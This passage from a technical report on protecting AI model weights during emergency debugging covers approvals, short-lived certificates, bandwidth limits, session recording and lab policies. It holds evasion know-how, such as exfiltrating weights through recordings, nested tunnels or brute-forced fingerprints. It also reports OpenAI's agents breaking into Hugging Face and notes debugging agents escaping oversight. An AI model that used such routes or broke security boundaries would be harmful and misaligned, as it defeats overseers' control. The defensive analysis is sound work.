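Requiring two approvals gives much less protection if one attacker can produce both. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any particular engineer's workstation. If the takeovers are independent, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of controlling both the requester's workstation and the approver's. But if both workstations run the same software and the attacker has found a flaw in it, the same attack may work on both. In that case, the chance of controlling both is close to 1%, and the second approval adds almost no protection.

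Barrett and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of multi-party approval in large organisations, where everyone's workstation is centrally managed. They propose what they call three-factor authorisation, in which the requester also confirms risky actions on a different kind of device, such as a hardened phone. The phone displays the requested action, so malicious software on the workstation cannot substitute another without the requester noticing.

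This confirmation does not protect against a dishonest engineer, who can confirm their own request, but a second person's approval does. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend using both for the riskiest actions, with the requester confirming on a phone and a colleague approving through an ordinary web page.

The server that collects approvals needs protection too. If the certificate authority only checks a database field marked "approved", anyone who can edit the database can approve any request. To prevent this, the approver's hardware key could sign the exact request, including the machine, role and time, and the certificate authority could verify that signature. An AI agent working under the requester's account should never count as the second person, because whoever controls the account also controls the agent.

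### How a short-lived certificate works

An ordinary SSH key gives standing access. The server keeps a list of public keys and admits anyone who has a matching private key until somebody deletes the entry. On a cluster with thousands of servers, people forget to delete entries.

A certificate authority replaces these lists. Each server stores only the authority's public key, and access works as follows:

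1. The engineer's laptop creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to the authority.
2. The authority checks the approval and writes a certificate containing the public key, the engineer's name, the role, a start time and an end time. It can also restrict the network address from which the certificate works.
3. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key.
4. When the engineer connects, the server verifies the signature, compares the times with its clock and checks that it accepts the role. The laptop then proves that it has the matching private key.

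Standard SSH certificates have no field for the destination machine. The operator can restrict a certificate to one server by creating a role name that only that server accepts.

The server can make these checks without contacting the authority, so a login can still work when part of the network is down. Because the certificate expires, nobody has to remember to remove the access, and a thief who finds the certificate the next day can't use it. But anyone who steals the authority's private key can make a valid certificate for every machine that accepts it. That key belongs in a dedicated hardware module that signs certificates without revealing the key. The server's clock also needs protection, because turning it back would make an expired certificate valid again.

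Expiry only prevents new logins. It does not end four other things:

- **Open sessions.** SSH normally checks the certificate when the engineer connects. Someone who connects a minute before expiry can stay for hours unless the gateway closes the connection.
- **Programs left behind.** An engineer with enough permission can start a background process, schedule a task or add another key.
- **Other credentials.** Google warns that a person with a shell could steal credentials and use them to keep a foothold.
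- **Copied data.** Once data have left the machine, no expiry date can bring them back.

The gateway therefore needs its own timer. Google's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* list maximum session length as a separate control, though their recommended limit for cloud accounts is one day.

### How much could leave in an hour

The time limit matters more when the operator also limits outbound bandwidth. At 10 megabits a second, one hour carries:

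10 Mbit/s × 3,600 s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4,500 MB, or 4.5 GB

That is about 0.1% of a 4-terabyte model, such as Meta's two-trillion-weight model described earlier. The result depends heavily on the limit:

| Outbound limit | Data in one hour | Share of a 4 TB model | Time to copy the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kbit/s | 45 MB | 0.001% | 10 years |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.5 GB | 0.11% | 37 days |
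| 1 Gbit/s | 450 GB | 11% | 9 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 4.5 TB | 100% | 53 minutes |

A text session needs very little bandwidth. A traditional terminal screen shows 24 lines of 80 characters, or about 2 kilobytes, so 100 kilobits a second is enough to send six full screens every second. For most debugging, 10 megabits is much more than an engineer needs.

These times assume the thief copies the weights as they are. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen usually leaves the model usable and shrinks it from 4 terabytes to 1. At 10 megabits a second, copying the whole model would then take about nine days.

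The operator should count the total data sent across all sessions, because a thief can split a theft across several of them. If 100 machines each had a limit of 10 megabits a second, together they could send 450 gigabytes in an hour, as much as one machine with a limit of 1 gigabit a second.

The limit must also apply at the edge of the cluster. An administrator can remove a limit set on the node itself. Training also requires a very fast connection between the node and the rest of the cluster, which an intruder could use to copy weights to another internal machine with a faster route out. No bandwidth limit protects small secrets, such as a password or a short description of an unpublished training method.

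### Recording what the engineer did

A recording can discourage misuse and give reviewers something to check. The common methods capture different things:

| Method | What it stores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shell history | Commands typed at the prompt | Anything the user deletes or runs without saving to the history |
| Terminal capture | The text on the screen, and sometimes the keys pressed | What programs do without displaying it |
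| Log of executed programs | Each program started, with its arguments, user and time | Output, and what a program does once it is running |
| Safe-proxy log | Each requested command, who asked and who approved | What happens inside an approved program |

Terminal capture and execution logs work best together. If the engineer runs a script called check.py, the terminal capture contains the command and the script's output, and the execution log contains any other programs the script started. But if the script itself read the weights from memory and sent them elsewhere, that might not appear in either record, so the operator also needs a copy of the script and a log of network connections. A rule that only signed programs can run would prevent the problem, provided it covers scripts as well as compiled programs.

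Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can trivially avoid shell history and many similar records. Even a complete transcript can be hard to audit. Full-screen text programs redraw parts of the display, so a reviewer has to replay the session to read them. SSH can also carry several sessions over one connection, which makes the record harder to follow. Google automatically checks executed commands for malicious behaviour, but describes such detection as reactive and vulnerable to evasion.

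An engineer with administrator rights can stop a recorder that runs on the same machine, or edit its files. The gateway should therefore make the main recording and immediately send it to storage where the engineer cannot change or delete it. Each entry can include a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so that if someone later edits an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. If the recording stops, the gateway should end the session. Google logs SSH attempts both on the target machine and at a central proxy, so erasing one record would leave the other.

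**Encrypted and graphical sessions.** SSH encrypts its traffic, so a gateway can record a session's text only if it decrypts the connection and re-encrypts it on the other side. An engineer could still open a second encrypted connection inside the first, and the gateway would record only unreadable data. SSH can also transfer files and forward network traffic without showing anything on the terminal, so a gateway for training machines should block both. Recording a graphical session produces video, which is much harder to search than text, but engineers can usually debug a training node with a text terminal alone.

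**Secrets in the recording.** A transcript contains whatever appeared on the screen, which may include a password, a customer's text or part of the model. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* (2023), by the security-testing company Doyensec, warns that logs of command output can give attackers access to user data or secrets. An engineer could also steal model weights by printing them as text during a session and later copying them from the recording store, if the store has weaker protection than the node.

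The operator should therefore keep recordings inside the protected area, limit who can read them and log each reading. Google plans something similar for Encrypted Zone, a system still in preview. The production version will either disable raw log output or require a visible break-glass event to read it. Deciding how long to keep recordings is harder, because investigators may need them months later if they discover a theft late, but the secrets in them remain exposed until the recordings are deleted.

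### Review and rebuilding

The best reviewer depends on what the operator wants to find. Barrett and colleagues explain that Google usually has the engineer's own team review break-glass use, because teammates can recognise even a well-disguised action unrelated to the problem. A central team looks for break-ins, since an attacker may do one odd thing in each of several teams. For training machines, team review alone would be too weak because the reviewer may be the engineer's friend, so the central team should also review every session. This should be manageable if emergency logins are rare. A Google security team already audits each access to the company's most critical services.

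A review should also identify what tool would have made the login unnecessary. In the example, the engineer needed a list of storage connections. If somebody builds a tool that lists them, the next engineer with the same problem won't need a shell.

The last step is to rebuild the machine, even if the recording looks harmless, because somebody may have left altered software on it. The same reason applies to rebuilding a machine that returns from the test pool.

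NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes a way to enforce this for confidential virtual machines. Before a machine receives decryption keys, a separate service compares a cryptographic measurement of its software with an approved value. If somebody changed a measured component during emergency access, the values won't match, and the machine gets no keys until a reviewer approves the new version. An operator could apply the same rule to the keys that decrypt checkpoints. But measurements often cover only what the machine loads at startup, so the operator should restart it first to remove any program still running in memory.

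### Designs with no operator login

Some companies have removed emergency logins altogether. Apple leaves the remote shell and debugging tools out of Private Cloud Compute. It also blocks Developer Mode, the setting that enables such tools on its other devices. Each time a server restarts, a security chip creates a new random key for the data drive and discards the old one, so nobody can read what was stored there before.

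AWS, Amazon's cloud business, follows a similar rule for its Nitro System, which runs customers' virtual machines. Nobody at AWS can log in to the underlying servers or read the virtual machines' memory. Staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

AWS acknowledges that in rare cases its engineers cannot debug a subtle fault in place. They then work with the customer to reproduce it on dedicated debugging hardware outside production. AWS considers this less convenient but worth the trade-off.

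Nitro keeps out the cloud provider but not the customer's own staff, so a laboratory that trained a model on it would still have to remove its engineers' logins. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends a machine image with no interactive access, only trusted software, a firewall and read-only storage. Most of these measures could be applied to a training job, but because the storage is read-only, the job would have to write its checkpoints elsewhere.

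The break-glass procedure in NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets an operator restart or replace a confidential virtual machine, but does not provide unencrypted keys or a login that bypasses the protection. Restarting or replacing the machine would restore a job stopped by a one-off fault, but not one that hangs every time it runs.

Designs without a login also need to control diagnostic files, because a company that removes the shell but exports full crash dumps can still expose private data. When the security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, it covered both crash-dump export and administrator access, to check that a crash would not expose private data.

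The same applies to the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians work on a machine remotely. NVIDIA explains in its white paper on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that someone logged in to this controller can get the equivalent of a local screen and keyboard, and can control the power and firmware. An operator that removes SSH but leaves this controller open can still get into the machine.

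### What confidential GPU modes do to debugging tools

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocks several tools that engineers normally use. According to the white paper, it disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. It also disables JTAG, a hardware connection for debugging chips, and lets the management controller read only basic health information from the GPU.

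Profilers depend on this kind of data. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists Nsight Systems, the company's main tool for profiling whole applications, as blocked. The guide also warns that the standard function for timing work on the GPU gives inaccurate results. Training monitors that use this function to find slow ranks would need another clock.

NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but unblocks the performance counters. According to the release notes for *Trusted Computing Solutions* (NVIDIA, 2025), a GPU in this mode fails attestation, the check that a machine is in an approved state. If the key service requires attestation, the machine cannot get the keys to the frontier weights. Developer mode therefore suits the weight-free hosts described earlier, where engineers can profile the same code with random weights.

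Since confidential mode does not protect against an engineer inside the virtual machine, the operator still has to remove logins and debuggers there.

Networking is a bigger obstacle for large training runs. As of late 2025, confidential mode did not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Without it, data sent between servers must first pass through ordinary memory, which slows the collective operations that training depends on. The August 2025 release also supported only one GPU per virtual machine on Blackwell. On the older Hopper generation it supported eight, but left the traffic between them unencrypted.

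Encryption could also cause long runs to crash. Each encrypted transfer between the processor and a Hopper GPU uses up a number that must never repeat with the same key, and NVIDIA warns that the application crashes if these numbers run out. The eight-GPU mode cannot change keys while running, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

Newer hardware removes some of these limits. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection within a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. But a 100,000-GPU job would span about 1,400 such racks, and much of its traffic would travel between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, inference ran almost as fast in confidential mode as without it. Training exchanges far more data between servers than inference does, so that result is only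 mildly encouraging for training.

### What training would lose without logins

A training cluster could copy much of Apple's or AWS's approach, but with some costs:

- **Faults that vanish on restart.** An engineer could no longer examine a live machine in a way that nobody had planned for. In the 02:00 example, the team would have to write, review and sign a new diagnostic program while the job waited.
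- **Code compiled during the run.** Apple prevents its servers from creating new executable code while they are running. Training software often compiles GPU routines during a job, so engineers would have to compile and sign these in advance.
- **Local checkpoints.** If each restart made the drive unreadable, a restarted server would have to fetch its checkpoint from another machine, which takes longer.
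- **Quick experiments.** Engineers sometimes change a setting on one machine to test a theory. Each such test would need a reviewed release.

The first drawback is probably the most serious, but it should arise rarely if automation handles as many failures as it did for Llama 3. The operator can reduce it further by preparing diagnostic programs in advance and keeping reviewers on call to approve new ones at night. AWS's method of reproducing faults elsewhere would work for many of the remaining software problems, but for few of those that appear only at full scale.

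Most of the slowdown comes from confidential computing, not from removing logins. A laboratory that owns its cluster could remove every shell and debugger and still use ordinary GPU modes, fast networking and approved profilers. It would have less protection against someone who controls the server than confidential computing offers, but it would avoid the main risks of an emergency shell. If automation already handles a run's failures well, this looks like a better starting point than a shell with elaborate approvals.

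## What laboratories and security standards require for access to weights

Anthropic and OpenAI both let some employees access model weights, but only with a second person's approval. Their published rules cover access to weights in general, not emergency logins specifically. But an engineer with a shell on a training machine can often read the weights in its memory, so a login should get at least the same checks as a request for a weights file. Security specialists planning for attacks by foreign governments want much stricter rules.

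### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic described its main controls on access to weights in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). An employee who needs access must confirm their identity with a hardware key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic does not say how long that period is or what happens if no approver answers, and both matter during an outage.

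Limiting how many people have access to the weights at any moment protects against the takeover of a single account. It also makes monitoring easier, because the security team has fewer accounts to watch closely.

As described earlier, someone could also get to the weights by changing training code. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It also requires extra reviews of some changes and a designated team for each critical part of these repositories. The company does not specify which changes get extra reviews, so a change to a training job's diagnostic code may not get one.

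Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary when it announced them and gave no figure, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. Setting the limits had the more immediate benefit of making staff find out what data was leaving and why. The company expects it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

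### How Anthropic's rules changed by August 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that gave staff only the permissions their work needed, according to the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned research tools that would not need direct access to weights. Its later reports do not confirm that it carried out these plans in full. In February 2026 it still defined one group of insiders as people who have persistent access or can request temporary access, which suggests that some persistent access remained.

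That month Anthropic rewrote the policy and began publishing regular risk reports. In the first of these, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. Six of them would directly affect an engineer who logs in to fix a training run:

| Control | Likely effect on an emergency login |
|---|---|
| A second employee approves access | The on-call engineer cannot act alone |
| Privileged cloud accounts re-authenticate every hour | The engineer has to log in again during a long session, and a stolen credential soon stops working |
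| Only approved company devices can connect | The engineer cannot use a personal laptop |
| Requests must come from approved network locations | A thief cannot use a stolen credential from their own servers |
| Staff cannot write weights to cloud storage outside the protected area | The engineer cannot save a checkpoint to a private account |
| Outbound data has a speed limit | Copying a whole model takes longer and is easier to notice |

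The hourly limit, which the 2025 account did not include, applies to cloud identities. The report does not specify whether an open shell on a training machine also closes after an hour. As described earlier, a session can outlast the credential that opened it.

Under another of the ten controls, Anthropic allows only approved software to run, which is one of the defining features of a locked-down node. Its description of this rule covers employees' devices but does not state whether the rule also covers the machines that train models. On a laptop, the rule blocks malware that might steal an engineer's credentials, but it would not stop the engineer from starting a debugger on a training node.

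Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary that appeared the next day, lists the same ten controls and reports that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The February list had one visible redaction, on the rule that a second employee must approve access. The published wording of that rule is therefore incomplete, and the redacted text could describe an exception for emergencies, a technical weakness, or something less important.

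Anthropic has also changed its reason for excluding some attackers. In its 2025 policy, it excluded government programmes that target the company specifically, including through compromised employees, because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. By February 2026, its reason was that defending against such attackers and against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had achieved. According to the August commentary, the company now adds that no frontier developer meets that standard.

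The newer explanation is more candid and less reassuring. It no longer assumes that a stolen model would be of little use to a government. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, partly because its new computing capacity comes from several providers with uneven security. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as the company closes easier ways to use its models without safeguards.

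### Who counts as an insider

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security covers, in what it calls a minor revision. Its policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government. The revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders", along with any insider whom a government has compromised. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to those systems.

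This definition depends on a person's access, not their skill. An on-call engineer who can request break-glass access is a sophisticated insider even if they know little about hacking. The policy covers a skilled spy for a rival company who works in marketing and cannot request access to those systems, because that person is a "basic" insider.

The controls still apply to people in the excluded group. A dishonest engineer needs a colleague's approval and faces the outbound limit. But Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop the engineer, and everyone who can request emergency access is in the excluded group. The policy covers a rival company's espionage team, but one of that team's simplest methods would be to bribe somebody with access.

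One critic in an online debate about the policy objected that the definition excludes hundreds of people who have the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. Some work outside Anthropic and have interests opposed to the company's, and the critic did not think a reader would expect "insider" to cover them. The main example is probably staff at the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all host Anthropic's models.

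The critic also pointed out that permission to use weights does not cover every use of them. Someone may be authorized to run a job on the weights but not to copy them to a new machine or to work without detailed logging. If they do either, it makes sense to treat it as a security breach. A definition along these lines would suit emergency access better than Anthropic's does. Under it, an engineer who was approved to read system messages but copied a checkpoint would be an attacker that the policy is supposed to stop.

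Anthropic's case is that it stated the exclusion openly and has not left outside hosts unprotected. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access. It also committed to improving its defences against insiders as it moves to higher security levels. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that it misled people, but it does not answer the objection about scope, because requiring insider protections is weaker than claiming that they work against people with access.

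AI agents make the definition harder to apply. An agent that debugs training runs may have the same access as an engineer, and it can act much faster. According to the August commentary, Anthropic's automated review of its internal AI use does not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters. Until it does, a rule that requires only people to get approval could leave an agent working on a cluster that holds the weights with less supervision than its user.

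### OpenAI's access controls

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a service called AccessManager, which sends each access request to the approvers named in company policy. How strict the rules are depends on the resource. Storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person, and permission for sensitive resources expires unless the employee renews it.

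AccessManager also used OpenAI's GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles. An employee searched for the resource they needed, and the model proposed a role that gave access to it. This helps because people in a hurry tend to request a broad role they know will work. A person still had to choose the role, and other people had to approve the most sensitive ones, so a bad suggestion could not grant access by itself.

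At that time OpenAI's research systems could contact only addresses on an approved list, whereas Anthropic limits how fast data can leave. A thief may be able to get past the list by uploading files to an approved site, or past the speed limit by taking something small, so an operator that expects emergency logins should use both.

The 2024 post is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, is the company's current public summary of how it meets the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI lists four groups of security measures in it:

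- For unreleased weights, it encrypts stored and moving copies, monitors them continuously, and uses multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logs.
- For the interfaces through which people and programs use unreleased weights, it admits only authorised staff, reviews their access regularly, monitors use and limits its rate.
- Against insiders, it screens and trains employees and contractors, looks for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments with outbound connections restricted by default.
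- To check that these measures work, it uses outside audits, penetration tests and red teams (people who imitate attackers).

This broad list gives little detail on protecting weights while they are in use, which is the situation that matters for debugging. Encrypting weights in storage and in transit does not protect them while a GPU is using them. The section on interfaces comes closest to covering a login on a training machine. In it, OpenAI commits to monitoring the use of access, but writes only that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access. The framework also gives multi-party approval as an example of an access control but does not specify which actions need it, so an engineer could not tell from this text whether opening a shell on a training node requires one approval, two or none.

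OpenAI tightened its rules after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It described the changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also required stronger isolation for code that models write, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing privileges.

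When OpenAI published the statement, many workloads involving Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities, did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

The statement mentions standing privileges only briefly and does not specify whether OpenAI removed them from people, programs or both. Programs may well have been the main target, because the change appears in a passage about services and the boundaries between them. On a training cluster, removing programs' standing access would matter as much as removing an engineer's permanent login, since diagnostic agents often have standing access too.

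If OpenAI's monitoring system detects that an AI agent has likely breached a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The work therefore stops when people are unsure or slow, much as an unanswered request for emergency access should stay refused.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 Standard

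OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these rules for the threats they face now. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a longer scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, with five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who attack easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' highest priorities.

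RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to separate scales, though they are easy to confuse. RAND's level 3 includes insiders among the threats to defend against, while ASL-3 excludes insiders who can get access to weights.

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn level 5 into detailed requirements in their SL5 Standard. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

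The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Those at the highest level, called custodians, undergo the deepest background checks, repeated every 13 months. At least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. An operator can enforce this with an approval system or by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can use it alone. A split key is stronger because an attacker who takes over the approval system still does not have the key.

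The rules for buildings would change emergency debugging even more than the rules for approval. In the invented example from the previous section, an engineer needed to examine a storage fault at 02:00. Under the draft standard, the engineer would face several new obstacles:

- The engineer could not connect from home. The protected network has no outside connections, and people can use it only from inside shielded secure areas.
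- Two authorised people would have to be present in the area. Anyone who is not a custodian, including a technician from the storage supplier, would need a custodian beside them throughout the visit.
- Nobody could bring in a phone or join a video call, so the supplier could not watch the screen and give advice.
- The engineer could not write a quick diagnostic script on the affected machine, because of the draft's ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves.

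A laboratory would therefore need people on site at night. Keeping two custodians there around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees per site before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with 100,000 GPUs can easily afford this, but it may find it harder to recruit enough people who can both pass the checks and debug a training run.

The draft has no break-glass exception and no separate rules for maintenance or remote sessions. The first version is limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, and its writers expect laboratories to adopt most other controls from existing high-security standards. NIST's rules for remote maintenance, described earlier, would probably apply that way. But a future version will have to specify whether an engineer may ever open a shell in a weight enclave, since a shell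 that runs only signed programs might not count as interactive coding.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outbound data, so that an administrator cannot raise it with a command. They list the size of the limit as an open question. Anything too large for the connection would leave on encrypted drives. Diagnostic data would have to share the connection with everything else that leaves the enclave, which is another reason to analyse stack traces inside the enclave and send out only the result.

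The draft also calls for GPUs that do not exist yet. They would decrypt data only internally and encrypt it again before the server could read it. The server could not override this, even with administrator rights. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement because their memory protection still depends on the server's processor.

Such chips would solve one of the main problems with emergency logins, because checkpoints in a server's ordinary memory would be encrypted and an engineer with a shell or a tracing program would find nothing worth stealing. But the chips would also make numerical faults harder to investigate, because an engineer could no longer look at suspicious values from the server and would need a signed program to examine them on the GPU.

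Signing each program may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn about attacks that combine several approved operations to leak data. For example, a diagnostic program might compute a fingerprint of any block of memory, so that engineers can compare machines without seeing the contents. This is safe for a large block. But a two-byte weight has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker who can request its fingerprint can try them all until one matches. By repeating this, the attacker could recover the model one weight at a time. The program should therefore refuse small blocks and limit the number of requests.

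### Exceptions and approval times

Both companies acknowledge exceptions to their rules. In 2024 OpenAI described exceptions as sometimes vital for research, provided that other controls compensated for them. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as unfinished work, along with better measures of whether staff resolve exceptions on time. On a training cluster, an exception might be a debugging tool that someone allowed for one investigation and never removed.

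These documents are good evidence of what the companies have promised and how they designed their controls, but poor evidence of daily practice, because neither company gives the number of exceptions, how often staff use them, or how long an approval takes. The published descriptions would fit a system that approves almost every request within ten seconds as well as one that reviews requests carefully.

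The companies probably have the figures already, since an approval system can easily record when a request arrives and when somebody answers it. Outsiders could learn a good deal from monthly figures on requests, refusals, median waiting time and exceptions older than 30 days, and an attacker would gain little from them. If a company considered even those too sensitive to publish, it could show them to an independent reviewer. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already provides for outside review, with sections on choosing the reviewers and on what they can see.

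### What stronger controls would cost

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much strong security would slow research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that it could slow research a lot, because anything beyond basic work with weights could require a randomly chosen colleague to inspect all the code and every command.

Anthropic, by contrast, reported that its new controls on code changes did not significantly reduce engineering speed. It published no measurements to support this, but the claim is plausible because most software companies already review code before using it, and Anthropic uses its Claude model to help review routine changes.

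The two statements are compatible because they concern different controls. Anthropic's claim covers changes to certain code repositories, while Greenblatt's argument also covers the commands people type while they work, including experiments they run once and discard.

With almost any reasonable numbers, inspecting all the work people do with weights takes far more staff time than approving access to them. In an invented example, 100 people each work with weights for 40 hours a week. If each person makes one access request a week and an approver spends five minutes on it, approvals take about 8 of the team's 4,000 hours, or 0.2%. If a colleague must also inspect 20 hours of each person's work a week, and inspection takes a quarter as long as the work, that adds 500 hours, or 12.5%, not counting time spent waiting for an inspector.

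OpenAI has made the strongest public statement that security can be burdensome, reporting that its new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI's account makes it harder to argue that strong security imposes almost no burden. But most of the burden came from isolating and monitoring AI models, so the account doesn't show how much time people would lose to inspections.

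Choosing the inspector at random takes little effort and makes collusion harder. If a dishonest engineer has one accomplice among 50 possible inspectors and can choose who reviews the request, the second approval gives no protection. With a random choice, the engineer has a 2% chance of getting the accomplice. The system must also stop people from cancelling and resubmitting a request until an accomplice is selected.

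Choosing the approver at random works much less well in an emergency. If only three approvers are on call at 02:00 and one is the accomplice, the accomplice has a one in three chance of being chosen. An operator could compensate by having a second colleague, chosen at random from everyone, inspect the recording the next day. This would not prevent a theft, but the engineer would know that someone they could not choose would review the session.

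The easiest way to reduce the time spent on inspections is to move work away from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers and AI systems run quick, unreviewed experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. Debugging on hosts without weights follows the same approach. If nine-tenths of the work in the earlier calculation could move to such hosts, inspections would take 1.25% of the team's time instead of 12.5%.

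## Incidents and access logs: how emergency access and debugging data go wrong

Moving debugging away from the weights only helps if the debugging data contains no secrets. Microsoft suspects that one of its most powerful keys leaked through a debugging environment, and a hacking group linked to the Chinese government later used that key to read US officials' email. During outages at Google and Facebook, security measures kept out the companies' own engineers. In Norwegian hospitals, staff used an override so often that it became routine. None of these cases involved a training cluster, so some of their lessons apply only partly.

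### The signing key that Microsoft lost

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. It used the key to forge login tokens, the digital passes that a mail server accepts if they carry a valid Microsoft signature. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's mail service for organisations accepted the same key, so the group could open almost any mailbox on it.

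In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this explanation of the theft:

1. In April 2021, the system that signs consumer logins crashed and wrote a crash dump.
2. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) left it in.
3. Staff believed the dump contained no keys and moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which is connected to the internet.
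4. A scanner that looks for stray credentials missed the key.
5. Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account that had access to the debugging environment, and probably copied the dump.

Each step is plausible, but in March 2024 Microsoft added a correction stating that it had never found a dump containing the key. Microsoft also wrote that the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in it. It had earlier described moving the dump as consistent with its standard debugging process, and it now explained that it meant only that nothing prohibited the move at the time.

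The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group got the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that the group had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its September account was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only four months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

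| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 forged tokens with a key from 2016 | Established |
| The group entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account | Microsoft reported this to the Board |
| That intrusion was connected to the 2023 attack | Microsoft's belief, because it knows of no other intrusion by the group |
| The key left the signing environment by mistake and the group found it in a debugging environment | Microsoft's leading hypothesis |
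| A crash dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft first presented this as a finding, but has found no such dump |

The incident is a useful warning, even though it doesn't prove that a crash dump leaked a key. Microsoft considered the route realistic enough that it now prohibits staff from taking crash-dump material out of production. It has also admitted that its credential scanners have limitations.

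Two of Microsoft's mistakes mattered regardless of how the group got the key. The first was keeping the key in service. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but staff replaced these keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. The key would have been useless to the group in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on time. Training operators will also be tempted to put off replacing credentials, since replacing one during a run can interrupt the run.

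The second mistake was deleting logs too soon. By 2023, Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown whether anybody copied a dump in 2021. A training operator can avoid this problem by keeping a list of every diagnostic file that leaves the cluster, with its size, its destination and who moved it. The list would be small enough to keep for years.

### What a dump could carry out of a training cluster

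A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most, so even a small dump can hold a whole one. Model weights are much larger. In Llama 3's layout, each GPU held 1/128 of the weights, or about 6.3 gigabytes, so a full dump from one GPU would give a thief less than 1% of the model.

This protection disappears if the operator collects too many dumps. If every GPU writes a full dump when a job aborts, one failure of a 16,384-GPU job would produce about 1.3 petabytes of dumps containing 128 copies of the model. A thief would need only 128 of the files to assemble one copy.

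Even if each failure produces only one dump, the dumps can together cover most of a model. Llama 3's training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. If each stop had produced a dump from one randomly chosen GPU, the collection would have covered about 96% of the model. The pieces would not fit together exactly because they would come from different stages of training, but weights change slowly late in a run, so a thief might still find them useful. An operator that keeps dumps at all should delete them within days.

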